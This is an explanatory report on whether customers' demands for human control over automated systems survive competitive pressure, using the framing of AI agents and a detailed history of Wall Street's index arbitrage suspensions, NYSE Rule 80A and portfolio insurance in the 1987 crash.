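# How buyers' caution about automation has fared against profit, from program trading to AI agents

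## What counts as buyer caution, and how competition can reduce it

Buyer caution is a customer's demand that an automated system stay under human control or within a predictable scope, or a refusal to deal with firms that run such systems any other way. A company that buys scheduling software but has a manager approve every roster is cautious, and so is a client who leaves a supplier because of how it uses automation. Competition tests whether customers who first insist on human control keep insisting once rivals profit without it. Firms and public authorities in securities trading, consumer lending, aviation, urban rail and office administration all faced some version of this question before anyone sold AI agents.

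AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The teams that deploy them have mostly limited how long they run without a human. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of the systems surveyed run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes. If buyers prefer limited, controllable agents, developers can make money by building them, and the market can do some of what regulators would otherwise have to do, but only as long as buyers keep that preference.

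Buyers' caution might end for benign or less benign reasons. On the benign side, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that users, who have to keep checking on today's unreliable agents, may prefer to grant more autonomy as reliability improves. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act for themselves have an economic advantage over those whose every action a human must approve, so people who use autonomous systems will outcompete people who don't. According to the essay, law and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but the competitive pressure will remain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that those who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." All of these are predictions, which can be compared with what happened in older industries.

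### Buyers, operators and veto holders

In that record, it matters a good deal whether the caution was the buyer's or the operator's. The buyer pays for the system or the service it provides. The operator is the firm or authority that runs the system, and may also be the buyer. An office that installs its own software is both, whereas a train passenger buys a journey from an operator without seeing how the train is controlled.

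The people who bear the loss when a system fails may not be the ones who bought it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A veto holder, such as a regulator or a union, can block a step in automation whatever buyers want.

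Much of what looks like buyer caution in the record was a veto holder's caution. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a human stays at the controls and nobody sells a version without one. But they respond differently to competition. A buyer who loses money by insisting on a human can stop at any time, while a firm under a staffing rule has to keep the human. Its rivals are bound by the same rule, so they can't undercut it by automating. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, includes a defence surveillance case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That requirement rules out moving the human to a supervisory role, however good the technology gets and whatever customers prefer.

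Market pressure can also weaken veto holders. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents, and mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents. On his reading, competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralised the insurers and national administrations that were supposed to keep shipowners in check.

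### When a control is worth its cost

A human check costs money every year but prevents a loss only in a year when something goes wrong. American negligence law has a well-known way to weigh the two, which comes from a case about a missing human attendant. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines carelessly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

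The Second Circuit decided the appeal in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. The court held that the barge's owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours and had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

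Hand's formula tells a court what an owner ought to have done. A prediction of what a buyer *will* do needs one more term, because a buyer who looks only to profit counts only the losses that land on the buyer. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the control, including the profit on any business lost to less cautious rivals. Let p be the yearly chance of the failure that the control would prevent, L the total loss from that failure, and s the buyer's share of the loss. The buyer keeps the control while

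$$C < s \times p \times L$$

(A check that would catch only half the failures has half the value, so p should count only the failures it would catch.)

A hypothetical wholesaler uses software to pay its suppliers and employs a clerk, at $60,000 a year, to approve each payment. Without her, there would be a 5% chance each year of a runaway error costing $4 million, all of which the wholesaler would bear. She therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $4 million, or $200,000 a year, which is more than three times what she costs.

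Now some rivals let their clerks go, pay suppliers within the hour, get better terms in return, and undercut the wholesaler. The wholesaler loses $50,000 of profit a year while one rival does this, and $180,000 once most of them do. These losses raise C from $60,000 to $110,000 and then to $240,000. At $240,000, the wholesaler does better without the clerk, even though the software is as error-prone as it was when she started.

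If all the firms had kept their clerks, each would still have found it worthwhile to keep them. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers, who might all prefer to take more care but each take less because the others may not wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The pressure depends on how much a firm gains by moving early, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better. Where they do, rivals' adoption adds little to C.

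C can also rise for a reason that has less to do with rivals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If human approval takes half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the speed of the whole. The faster the automated part becomes, the more output the firm gives up by waiting for the human.

Even without competitors, a buyer can abandon a precaution if its share of the harm, s, is small. Suppose a chemical works has an automated valve above a river and pays an attendant $150,000 a year to watch it. Without the attendant, there is a 1% chance each year of a spill that does $50 million of damage, so the attendant prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year, more than three times the salary. But most of the damage would fall on fisheries and towns downstream, and the company would pay for only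 a tenth of it. The company's own expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $50,000 a year, which is less than the salary, so it dismisses the attendant. A court or legislature that raised the company's share above 30% would make it profitable to hire the attendant back.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a legal article, objects to adding everyone's burdens and losses into one sum. It proposes comparing them in pairs, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. This is a proposal about what the law should demand, while the condition above only predicts what a profit-seeking buyer would choose. But both depend on the fact that the party who pays for a precaution is often not the party it protects.

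When s is small, buyers need a motive other than their own finances to be cautious, and such motives exist. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-driven company an abstraction, and point out that employees care what their products do to people. In its *resisted technological temptations project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which ethical concerns, or risks to people with no recourse, overcame large incentives to pursue a technology. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (studies that deliberately infect volunteers). Those cases mostly concern whether to use a technology at all, which is a starker choice than whether to keep a person watching one the buyer already owns.

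Competition doesn't always reduce safety, either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build one provider's language model into their products and lose reputation or face penalties when accidents result. A firm that makes its system safer lowers its own costs and takes sales from the others. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from sales that move between firms, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

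Tsoy's formulas show by how much. A fall in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. (More competition can still lower the total spent on safety, since it also thins the profits that safety would protect.)

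Judging by Tsoy's own assumptions, I doubt this carries over very far to a human check. Safety in the model comes from extra training data, which never makes the product less useful, whereas a clerk who approves each payment slows the payments down. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that firms pay for their accidents, which the chemical works mostly did not.

### Erosion, learning and replacement

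Rivals are only one reason the wholesaler might let its clerk go. In the story so far, the cause was erosion, which means loosening a human control because keeping it costs profit or business, without new evidence that loosening it is safe.

Suppose instead that the rivals never moved, and that good records from many firms showed the chance of a runaway error to be 1% a year, not the 5% everyone had assumed. The expected loss falls to $40,000, less than the clerk's salary, so the wholesaler is right, on its own accounts, to drop her. This is learning, in which a firm loosens a control because experience has shown the system to be reliable. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted to take this path, starting with humans in direct control and then, as confidence grew, moving to "incrementally release the human."

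Or the wholesaler might install a hard limit that blocks any payment without a matching order. If the limit costs $5,000 a year and stops the same errors, the clerk adds almost no protection. The wholesaler may be as cautious as before, but with a rule or technical limit in place of the human check.

The substitute may not do the same job as the precaution it replaces. In *Carroll Towing* the court held that mooring a barge properly before leaving does not always excuse the bargee's absence. Good ropes make a barge less likely to break away, but someone still has to be there to notice a leak and call for help. Rasmussen also says that people tend to adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, citing radar and anti-lock brakes.

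Caution can erode without anyone deciding to reduce it. Rasmussen describes workers looking for easier ways to do a job while managers press for cheaper ones, so that practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe. His example is the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each been saving time or money within their own department, and none of them could see the whole operation. When a system has several layers of defence, losing one has no immediate visible effect because the others still work. A clerk who approves four hundred payments an hour can hardly check them, but an outsider would count the control as intact because the clerk is still employed.

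This also makes erosion easy to mistake for learning, since a firm that has dropped a safeguard will usually still have a clean record. If the true risk of a runaway error is 5% a year, a firm without a clerk has an 86% chance of getting through three years unharmed. If the true risk is 1%, the chance is 97%, so three years without an error barely help to distinguish the two risks. A firm would need 59 such years before a 5% risk became implausible by the usual one-in-twenty standard. No buyer waits that long, but 59 similar firms could gather the same evidence in one year by pooling their records, if their errors are independent. The first thing to look for in a historical case is therefore safety data that existed before the control was loosened, from enough operators to be informative.

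The order of events also helps distinguish erosion from replacement. Under erosion, rivals' gains or a loss of customers should come shortly before the change. Under replacement, the new limit should already be working when the human leaves. It also matters who moved first, because an operator with long experience and enough business has probably learned something, while one that held out until its customers left probably hasn't. The answer can differ between firms in one industry, since the first may loosen a control on good evidence and the rest may copy it under pressure without looking at the evidence.

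A firm's stated reasons for removing a human check deserve less weight, since any firm would rather describe a saving as a safety judgement. They deserve more weight when they are awkward to admit, such as when a manager says the check had become too expensive. If the firm restores the check when business recovers, with no accident or new safety data in between, it very likely removed the check to save money.

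## Wall Street's suspensions of index arbitrage, 1988 to 1990

Between 1988 and 1990, large American brokerages twice stopped doing index arbitrage, which was profitable, because customers objected to it, and each time some of the biggest resumed within a year. Index arbitrage profits from a gap between the price of a stock-index future and the price of the stocks in the index. It was the most disputed form of program trading, which means buying or selling many stocks as one order, usually sent by computer.

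The brokerages were the operators here, and the buyers were the fund managers and small investors who paid them commissions. These customers withdrew their business, or threatened to, from firms that did index arbitrage. They weren't asking for a person to approve each order. Furbush, in *Program Trading in Context*, reports that people made the decisions on every trading floor he had seen, and that computers mainly routed the orders.

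### How the trade works

A stock-index future is a contract to buy or sell the value of an index on a set date at a price agreed now. Someone who wants to hold the index in three months' time can buy the stocks today or buy the future. Buying the stocks ties up money that could have earned interest, but it brings in dividends. The fair price of the future is therefore

$$F = S(1 + (r - d)t)$$

where S is the index today, r the yearly interest rate, d the yearly dividend yield and t the time to expiry in years. With the index at 340, interest at 8%, dividends at 3% and three months to go, F is 340 × 1.0125, or 344.25.

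Suppose the future trades at 342. An arbitrageur who owns the stocks sells them at 340 and buys the future. Over the three months the proceeds earn 6.80 in interest, and the arbitrageur misses 2.55 in dividends. At expiry the future gives back the same position for 342. The gain is 340 + 6.80 − 2.55 − 342, or 2.25 points, whatever the index has done in the meantime. On $34 million of stock that comes to $225,000 before costs. (If the future is too dear, the arbitrageur sells it and buys the stocks.)

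The gain is under 1% and the gap may close within minutes, so traders needed computers to sell hundreds of stocks almost at once. The gaps are widest when prices are moving fast, so an arbitrageur tends to sell stocks when the market is already falling. Critics blamed the practice for making falls worse.

### The 1988 suspensions

Program trading became notorious with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. In January 1988 Robert Kirby, head of the $15 billion fund manager Capital Guardian Trust, disclosed that he had cut his business with Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers by 20% to 25%. He thought index arbitrage made the market more volatile, but much of his complaint was about a conflict of interest, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kirby Partially Boycotts 3 Brokerages*. A broker with an order to sell 300,000 shares for a customer could first bet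 on a falling price in the futures market, then carry out the order and profit from the bet. Kirby objected to brokers having this opportunity whenever they traded for their own accounts while handling his orders, though he accused none of them of taking it.

He couldn't extend the boycott beyond 25% of his fund's business. He had found that past that point the fund could no longer get the best execution for its clients, because it depended on the big firms to handle large trades. Even the partial boycott probably cost the brokerages millions of dollars in commissions.

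Later that month Shearson Lehman and E. F. Hutton, which were merging, stopped index arbitrage for their own accounts, citing worries among clients and their own brokers. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Practice Halted by 2 Brokerages* also reported that the general decline in program trading had left fewer arbitrageurs at work, which had widened the gaps between futures and stocks and made the trade more profitable for those who continued.

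This pressure differs from the one on the wholesaler who employed a clerk to approve payments. The clerk became more expensive to keep as rivals let theirs go, whereas staying out of index arbitrage cost a firm more as rivals joined the suspension, because each firm that left the trade left more profit for the rest. A voluntary suspension of this kind therefore undermines itself, even if every firm believes in it at the start.

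Goldman stopped index arbitrage for its own account soon afterwards. It continued the practice for customers, which was by far the larger part of its index arbitrage business, and called the change "not significant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs Limits Own Index Trading*. In May 1988 Salomon, Morgan Stanley, Paine Webber, Kidder Peabody and Bear Stearns also stopped. By then all four of Kirby's targets had given up index arbitrage for their own accounts. His boycott was not the only pressure on them, because Congress had been holding hearings and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had been tightening its own rules. The five firms defended the practice while giving it up, and implied that they were acting only to quiet critics and head off regulation.

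The May suspension cost very little revenue. Salomon put its own-account index arbitrage at less than 0.2% of revenue, and Morgan Stanley put its own at about 0.5% for the first quarter. But an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *5 Brokerages Suspend Own Program Trades* estimated that the larger players could lose 10% to 20% of pretax profit, partly because their other business was doing badly.

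All five firms called the suspension temporary. By the time Morgan Stanley announced its return in February 1989, Bear Stearns was already back, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Morgan Stanley Resumes Program Trading for Its Account*. Bear Stearns may have returned much sooner, since it ranked third in the NYSE's first published count of program trades, for July 1988. The firm's chairman, Alan Greenberg, told reporters that index arbitrage was "one of the things we do to make the markets work better."

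Morgan Stanley explained that markets had become calmer and small investors had regained their confidence, and it promised to stay out of the market in periods of stress. This falls somewhere between learning and erosion. The feared harm hadn't happened lately, but the fear had always been about what index arbitrage does on a bad day, and calm markets provided no new test of that. Still, Morgan Stanley kept part of the restraint.

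### The fall of 13 October 1989

Eight months later, on Friday 13 October 1989, the Dow Jones industrial average fell 190 points after a buyout of UAL, the parent of United Airlines, collapsed. Over the next two weeks the Dow moved by as much as 85 points in a day. Stockbrokers complained that the swings were driving their customers out of the market.

Kemper Financial Services, a large Chicago money manager, then told Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Oppenheimer and Kidder that it would stop using them as brokers while they did program trading for themselves. It announced this on a Wednesday. By Friday, all but Kidder had given in and Kemper was ready to resume business with those three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity*. James Cayne, the president of Bear Stearns, said that "a lot of major clients" thought the firm shouldn't be doing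 it. Kemper's chief investment officer partly credited the firms' own stockbrokers, who had also protested.

On the Monday, Kidder stopped index arbitrage for its own account. Merrill Lynch, which had already done so in January 1988, stopped executing it for clients too. Merrill's leaders said that the investing public believed index arbitrage caused volatility, but did not say that they believed it themselves, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch, Kidder Peabody Curb Program Trades*.

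The episode showed what a single large customer can do, but the suspension didn't last. By mid-December Bear Stearns had decided to resume, and the Los Angeles Times' *ON THE RECORD* quoted Greenberg as explaining, "It is a necessary thing to do." The Los Angeles Times' *Program Trading Blamed for January Stock Contortions* reported that program trading of all kinds reached nearly 19 million shares a day in January 1990, almost twice November's level and the most since September.

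Kidder resumed index arbitrage in May 1990 with a restriction of its own. In a program trade, it would sell a stock only if the last trade had been at a higher price than the one before, so that its selling couldn't push a falling price lower. A strategist at Oppenheimer called the return "a shocking betrayal of the public." In the Los Angeles Times's *Attempting to Tame Program Trading*, program traders said that index arbitrage was profitable and that struggling brokerages were desperate for any profit.

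The table shows what five of the firms did in both rounds of suspensions. The last column gives their index arbitrage in the week ending 11 May 1990, in millions of shares, for clients and the firms' own accounts combined.

| Firm | Stopped for own account | Back by | After 13 October 1989 | Week to 11 May 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | May 1988 | February 1989 | Stopped for own account | 11.0 |
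| Bear Stearns | May 1988 (clients too) | February 1989 | Stopped for own account; resumption decided by mid-December | 7.4 |
| Kidder Peabody | May 1988 | October 1989 | Stopped for own account; back in May 1990 | 6.0 |
| Paine Webber | May 1988 | Stayed out | Stopped for clients too | None |
| Merrill Lynch | January 1988 | Stayed out | Stopped for clients too | None |

It isn't clear when Morgan Stanley and Oppenheimer resumed trading for their own accounts after October 1989, or whether Kemper withdrew its business again when Bear Stearns resumed.

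The firms that suspended index arbitrage longest were those that risked losing many small investors. Merrill, Paine Webber and Dean Witter all ran large networks of retail brokers. Dean Witter had already stopped program trading for customers in the summer of 1989, and it told the Los Angeles Times, for *Program Trading Debate Begins to Boil Over Again*, that its customers disliked the swings. Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns relied more on institutional clients, many of which were buying index arbitrage themselves. The commissions at risk outweighed the arbitrage profit for years at a retail firm, while at an institutional firm they did so for a few weeks after a frightening fall.

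Small investors may have cared less about program trading than their brokers claimed. Furbush cites a 1990 survey, sponsored by the NYSE, in which most investors had not heard of it. They ranked it second to last among 13 possible worries and ranked the honesty of stockbrokers first. Still, a 190-point fall can frighten an investor who doesn't know the name of the practice blamed for it, so the survey doesn't show that the brokers were wrong about why customers were leaving.

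### How much the brokerages gave up

Most of the suspensions covered only the trades that a brokerage made with its own money. In July 1988, two months after the five firms stopped, program trading still averaged 16.9 million shares a day, or 10.1% of the exchange's volume, according to the NYSE. About 65% of it was index arbitrage. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Firms Made 53% of Program Trades in July* reported that 62.6% of program trades were for clients and 29.9% were for the firms' own accounts. Nearly all the index arbitrage could therefore have been for clients, and the firms may have kept to the literal terms of their suspensions while index arbitrage continued.

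Kidder's volumes give a rough idea of how much trading one firm lost. It traded 34.6 million shares by index arbitrage in September 1989, or about 8.7 million a week. In the week to 11 May 1990, shortly before it announced its return, it traded 6.0 million, presumably all for clients. If the two periods are comparable, the suspension had reduced its index arbitrage by less than a third.

Whether this was a real concession depends on what the customer feared. Kirby objected to the conflict of interest that arises when a broker trades for itself, so a ban on own-account trading largely addressed his concern. Kemper said it was worried about volatility, and a pension fund's sell order moves the price just as much as a broker's. In 1988, when Bear Stearns was the only one of the five firms to stop for clients as well, Greenberg said that stopping only for the firm's own account would "create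 a subterfuge." In October 1989, Bear Stearns stopped for its own account but continued for clients, and Kemper accepted this.

Buyers also had trouble finding out who was behind program trades. The NYSE published no figures on program trading until August 1988 and began weekly reports only in November 1989, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Now Reports Program Trades Weekly*. Most of the clients who ordered the trades stayed anonymous, some by trading through large New York banks. Fund managers could therefore boycott a firm like Morgan Stanley but could hardly boycott an unnamed pension fund.

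### Did index arbitrage make price falls worse?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, thought so. Its study of October 1989 concluded that index arbitrage and other program selling had "significantly accelerated and exacerbated" the fall. The SEC suspected a loop in which sell programs push stock prices down, falling prices frighten other investors into selling futures, and the futures become cheap relative to the stocks again, which sets off more sell programs.

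The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures market, disagreed with the SEC's study. The CFTC (1988) had already questioned this "cascade theory" in its final report on the 1987 crash. Each agency's position favored the market it regulated.

The SEC was also divided internally. Furbush, one of its economists in 1987, found that prices on the day of the crash did not fall fastest in the five-minute intervals with the heaviest program selling. Index arbitrage was very heavy in the morning and tapered off after lunch, and the market then fell twice as fast as before. The SEC released his study only in May 1989, after months of negotiation over its wording.

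Furbush found that in calmer months, days with more program trading were also more volatile. He interprets this as volatility attracting arbitrageurs, and compares them to firefighters, who gather in large numbers at big fires they didn't start. But his evidence from the crash has a similar weakness. Arbitrage largely stopped that afternoon because trading had become risky and expensive, so the disorder may explain both the lack of arbitrage and the falling prices. A proper test needs something that reduces arbitrage on some volatile days but not on others, and the NYSE happened to supply one in 1990.

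### Rule 80A

In July 1990 the exchange amended its Rule 80A to restrict index arbitrage on days of large price moves. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points from the previous close, arbitrageurs could sell a stock in the S&P 500 index only after its price had ticked up. Once the Dow had risen 50 points, they could buy only after a tick down. The restriction ended with the trading day, or earlier if the Dow came back to within 25 points of the previous close. Kidder had imposed similar limits on itself in May, except that its limit on selling applied every day. The amendment began as a one-year trial and became permanent in 1991 with the SEC's approval.

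The rule replaced a promise to abstain with a limit on how firms could trade. It applied to every firm on the exchange, so obeying it did not lose a firm business to less scrupulous rivals there.

In *Another Day, Another Collar*, a working paper from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (the regulator of American national banks), Overdahl and McMillan (1997) examined 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when the rule took effect in the middle of the day. They compared these with 27 days from October 1986 through July 1990 when the Dow moved as far but the rule was not yet in place. For each day, they looked at the 90 minutes before and after the Dow's move passed 50 points.

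The rule sharply reduced index-arbitrage selling. On falling days, selling dropped from $124 million in the 90 minutes before the rule was triggered to $45 million in the 90 minutes after. On the comparison days, it rose from about $100 million to $130 million. Selling was thus only 28% of what Overdahl and McMillan would have expected without the rule. The part done for clients fell from $25 million to $2 million.

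The market changed much less. Stock and futures prices stayed linked, though gaps between them closed more slowly. The stock index moved to close roughly 7% of a gap each minute, down from 13%. The spread between buying and selling prices, which investors pay to trade, hardly changed. Minute-to-minute swings in stock prices shrank, by about half on days when the market fell, relative to the comparison group.

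After the initial fall, the index drifted a little further and then levelled off, with or without the rule. This result matters more for the cascade theory, which implies that the market should have kept sliding on days when nothing restrained the arbitrageurs. Arbitrage seems to have made falls on ordinary bad days more abrupt but not deeper. The study excluded days when the futures exchange's own trading limits came into force, which would include some of the most violent ones. It also did not test whether the rule had prevented crashes, because no standard model yields a prediction to check.

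The same data also show that own-account trading had recovered. Before the rule took effect on those falling days, member firms' trading for their own accounts made up $98 million of the $124 million of arbitrage selling, or 79%, compared with about two-thirds on the earlier comparison days. The figures don't identify the firms, and some of the growth may have come from specialist traders with no brokerage customers to offend. One of these, Susquehanna, did more index arbitrage than any of the big brokerages in the week to 11 May 1990. Across the market as a whole, though, the restraint that Kemper had obtained was gone.

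Rule 80A lasted until 2007. Its trigger stayed at 50 points while the Dow roughly tripled, so moves large enough to set it off became routine. The exchange imposed the restrictions 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998. In 1999 it changed the trigger to a 2% move, and the restrictions took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) gives the exchange's reasons for scrapping the rule. The exchange no longer believed that the restrictions affected volatility, and they applied to only one of the many strategies that had since developed. The SEC had remarked in 1999 that it might "make little sense to single out index arbitrage."

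The exchange's decision looks more like learning than anything the brokerages did. Evidence that the rule made little difference had been available for a decade, and the regulator had voiced doubts before the exchange acted. But the filing contains no new test, and its claim about volatility fits poorly with the calmer minute-to-minute prices that Overdahl and McMillan measured. The exchange also risked losing business. Furbush warned in 1991 that restricting arbitrage would send trading elsewhere, and by March 2006 more than 40% of member firms' program trading was done away from the NYSE. The filing doesn't mention this, so how much it influenced the decision is a guess.

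### Program trading's share of volume

In September 1989, the month before the second retreat, program trading made up 13.8% of the NYSE's volume, then a record. In the week of 13 to 17 March 2006, it made up 68.9%. Comparing the two figures is misleading in three ways if the rise is taken to mean that a practice customers had tried to stop went on to dominate trading on the exchange.

One is the method of counting. The exchange added up all the shares that program traders bought and sold, then divided by total volume, which counts each trade once. If one program trader sells 1,000 shares to another, that adds 2,000 shares to the numerator and 1,000 to the denominator, so the percentage could in theory reach 200%. As a proportion of all purchases and sales, program trading that week was 34.4%, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 68.9 Percent of NYSE Volume During Mar. 13-17*.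 By July the headline figure itself had fallen to 34.2%, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 34.2 Percent of NYSE Volume During July 3-7* (2006). The exchange had probably changed the denominator by then. Program traders were dealing in about a quarter fewer shares a day than in the expiry week, but the volume the exchange divided by had risen by about half, even though it was a holiday week.

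The week was also unusual because index futures and options expired on Friday 17 March, which always brings extra basket trades. The week before, program trading's share of NYSE volume was 57.0%, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 57.0 Percent of NYSE Volume During Mar. 6-10* (2006).

Very little of this program trading was index arbitrage. In the expiry week, index arbitrage made up 12.1% of program trading, or about 8% of the exchange's volume. In the week before, it made up 7.1% of program trading, or about 4% of volume. In July 1988 it had made up 65% of a much smaller program trading total, or between 6% and 7% of volume. Index arbitrage therefore had roughly the same share of the market as when Kemper and Kirby objected to it, though the market was ten times the size.

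The growth in program trading came from basket trades other than index arbitrage. Furbush had expected this in 1991, because pension and mutual funds were coming to own more of the market and wanted to trade whole portfolios at once. Nobody had organised a boycott over that kind of trade in 1988 and 1989. Trading for the brokerages' own accounts, however, rose from 29.9% of program trading in July 1988 to 39.5% in the expiry week of 2006.

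## Automated trading failures from 1987 to 2012 and the growth of automated trading

Economists never proved the harm that customers feared when they objected to index arbitrage, but three failures of automated trading between 1987 and 2012 did obvious damage. In October 1987 an automated hedging strategy sold heavily into a crash. On 6 May 2010 one computerised sell order helped to set off another crash. On 1 August 2012 a broker's faulty software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Customers seem to have abandoned an automated product in large numbers only after 1987, and that product had failed the people who paid for it. Regulators put limits on automated trading after 2010 and 2012, but high-speed firms still do close to half of all trading in American stocks.

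### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance was a service for pension funds that wanted to hold stocks without risking a large loss. They could buy put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, but these were expensive. The firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein sold the biggest pension funds a cheaper substitute, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. A computer model calculated how much of the fund should be in stocks at each level of the market. The fund sold stocks as prices fell and bought them as prices rose, and in theory this protected it as well as puts would have.

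A simplified rule of this kind is

$$E = m(V - F)$$

where V is the fund's value, F the lowest value it will accept, m a fixed multiplier and E the amount to hold in stocks. Take a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $75 million and a multiplier of 4. It holds 4 × $25 million, so all its money is in stocks. If the market falls 10%, the fund is worth $90 million and E drops to 4 × $15 million, or $60 million, so the fund has to sell $30 million of stock. The vendors' own models were more elaborate, but the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) reckoned that a typical one required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a fall of that size.

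The rule doesn't depend on why prices fell or who will buy. It also protects the fund only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If the market drops 25% before the fund in the example has sold anything, the fund's value is already at the floor, and any further drop takes it below.

After the crash, President Reagan set up the Task Force, known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. One of its members was Robert Kirby, whose partial boycott of the big brokerages became public the month the Commission reported. The Commission estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. Pension managers who bought the service had typically moved more money into stocks, expecting to get out quickly if the market fell sharply. This used up their safety margin, just as the drivers with anti-lock brakes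 did in Rasmussen's example.

Most vendors sold stock-index futures in Chicago instead of stocks, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. When this selling made futures cheap relative to the stocks, index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold stocks in New York, which pushed stock prices down too.

The slide began on Wednesday 14 October, with bad trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for corporate takeovers. The insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of stock that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market was down 10% and, under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other traders could work out that the insurers had more to sell, and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower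 prices.

On Monday 19 October the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of stocks directly. One institution sold 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. After about 2 p.m. the New York exchange's electronic order system was working so badly that many arbitrageurs gave up, and the futures fell to 20 points below the index. A fund still selling futures got roughly a tenth less than the quoted value of the stocks it was trying to protect. The Dow closed down 22.6% and the S&P 500 future down 29%. The insurers had sold only a small fraction of what their models required, and selling the full amount would probably have made the day worse.

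The Commission believed that mechanical selling by the insurers and a few mutual funds turned an ordinary decline into a crash. It argued that an "illusion of liquidity" had led the insurers to adopt a strategy that needed far more buyers than the market had. Bookstaber (2017), who was at the centre of the events, gives a similar account in *The Crash of 1987*, but emphasises that the stock market in New York was slower than the futures market in Chicago.

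The futures industry and its regulator were less convinced. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which draws on the CFTC's records of large traders, puts portfolio insurance at 12% to 24% of the selling in S&P 500 futures that Monday. The Commission's figure was over 40%, mostly because it left floor traders dealing for themselves out of total selling. The Commission's count of 34,500 contracts is 21% of the day's total of 162,000, which is within the CFTC's range. The two estimates of index arbitrage are also close, at 9% of New York volume in the CFTC's data and about 8% in the Commission's.

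So the dispute was about the cascade theory and how far a seller of that size can move prices. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry attributed much of the apparent gap between futures and stocks at the openings to trading delays and late price reports. The Commission accepted this for Monday's first hour, when many stocks had not yet opened and the index still contained Friday's prices. London was also down 10% by midday, before New York opened, though some American mutual funds were selling there. Portfolio insurance can't explain all of this. But a seller who will take any price pushes a market further than an ordinary seller of the same size, and in this case other traders knew that more selling was coming.

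Pension funds had bought portfolio insurance to protect them in a week like that of the 1987 crash, but those that sold more slowly than their models called for got only part of that protection. Portfolio insurance went out of favour after the crash, though it isn't clear how many funds dropped it or how quickly. The funds had little reason to return to it, because a pension fund without it lost no business to funds that had it, whereas a brokerage that gave up index arbitrage lost profit to its rivals. A fund also bore the loss itself when the product failed, so it had reason to be careful even without a regulator. Experience made these buyers more cautious because it showed that the system was less reliable than they had believed.

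They didn't extend the lesson to automation in general. Before the crash, index arbitrage normally made up 8% or 9% of New York volume, judging by the Commission's remark that 17% was twice the usual level. Its share was somewhat lower in July 1988, but by September 1989 program trading as a whole was at a record high.

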